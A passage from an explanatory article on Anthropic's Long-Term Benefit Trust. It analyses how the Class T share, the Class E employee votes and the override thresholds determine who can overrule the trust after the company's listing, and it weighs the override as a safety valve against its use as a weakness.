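Other clauses also puzzled Stein-Perlman because they seemed to keep the Class T share in existence until the trust chose to convert it, and to stop Anthropic from weakening the share's holder in the meantime. On that reading, no stockholder majority could have used the certificate to disempower the trust without its consent.

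The September 2026 certificate supports this reading. According to loops, it had no provision letting other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. The writer concluded that any power to dismantle the trust had to be in the still unpublished trust agreement. That would fit the investors' "kill switch", which Fortune (2026) had also reported in June.

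### Who can overrule the trust now

The listing changed who holds the removal power. Removal procedures that depended on preferred stock no longer fit the company's five classes of common stock. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

The employees would vote through their Class E stock, which carries no claim on profits. Under the prospectus, its holders can vote only on "certain limited matters". The founders don't receive any. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock. This keeps a rival's staff from voting on Anthropic's overseers.

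If each group decides by simple majority, an override takes four founders and more than half of the employees' votes. Public investors would have no part in the decision. A higher threshold for either group would protect the trust better.

The result would be similar if the old threshold of 85% of all voting power still applied and included the Class F share. The founders, with 50.1%, would need another 34.9%, which is about 70% of the Class A votes. Investors hold only 49.9%, so they could not reach 85% without the founders.

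On Mowshowitz's reading, outside investors have therefore lost the right that Fried and Reiter defended as a restraint on the trust. The chief executive and the president, whom the trust exists to check, are among those who gained it. They need the employees' support, but they also decide whom Anthropic hires and promotes.

The 2023 revolt by OpenAI's staff suggests such support may be easy to get in a crisis. Anthropic's employees might side with the trust if they thought a model was dangerous, and they would know more about the model than public investors. But they would be voting while their own shares were losing value.

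Anthropic would still have a legal duty to balance profit against its public purpose if the Class T share were eliminated. KSL reports that the company's rules require directors to follow the provisions on that purpose even if the share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission.

### Safety valve or weakness

The designers' first argument for an override is that people know little about this kind of structure. An account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, written by people who helped design the trust, presents it as a modest experiment. The designers made the stockholders' threshold rise over time so that the trust would be easiest to correct while it was new and hardest to change once it controlled the board. Anthropic's prospectus gives a similar reason for planning for the possible end of the Class T share, which is to "preserve long-term flexibility if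 circumstances change".

An override can also protect the mission if the trust is captured. If three trustees removed their colleagues and filled the board with allies, nobody inside the trust could undo it, but founders and employees could do so through the override.

Critics argue that a trust cannot check people who can overrule it. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Even an honest drafter could easily leave the trust without practical power, because it has to act against people with enormous sums at stake.

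Publishing the trust agreement answers part of this complaint, since outsiders can now check its terms. The new share structure also protects the trust from investors better than Stein-Perlman feared, but it gives less protection from the founders. The founders chose a structure that lets them overrule the trust with the support of only one other group, and Stokel-Walker notes that they also helped select the first trustees. How much this matters depends on whether their views on safety hold up under commercial pressure. The trust was supposed to guard against the possibility that they would not.

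Stein-Perlman also worried about a clause that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust agreement in court. An independent person told Stein-Perlman that the clause is normal in Delaware and relevant only if the trustees break the rules. Somebody must be able to sue trustees who ignore their duties. But the company can afford a long case much more easily than a trustee can, so the agreement should require Anthropic to pay the trustees' legal costs unless a court finds that they acted in bad faith.
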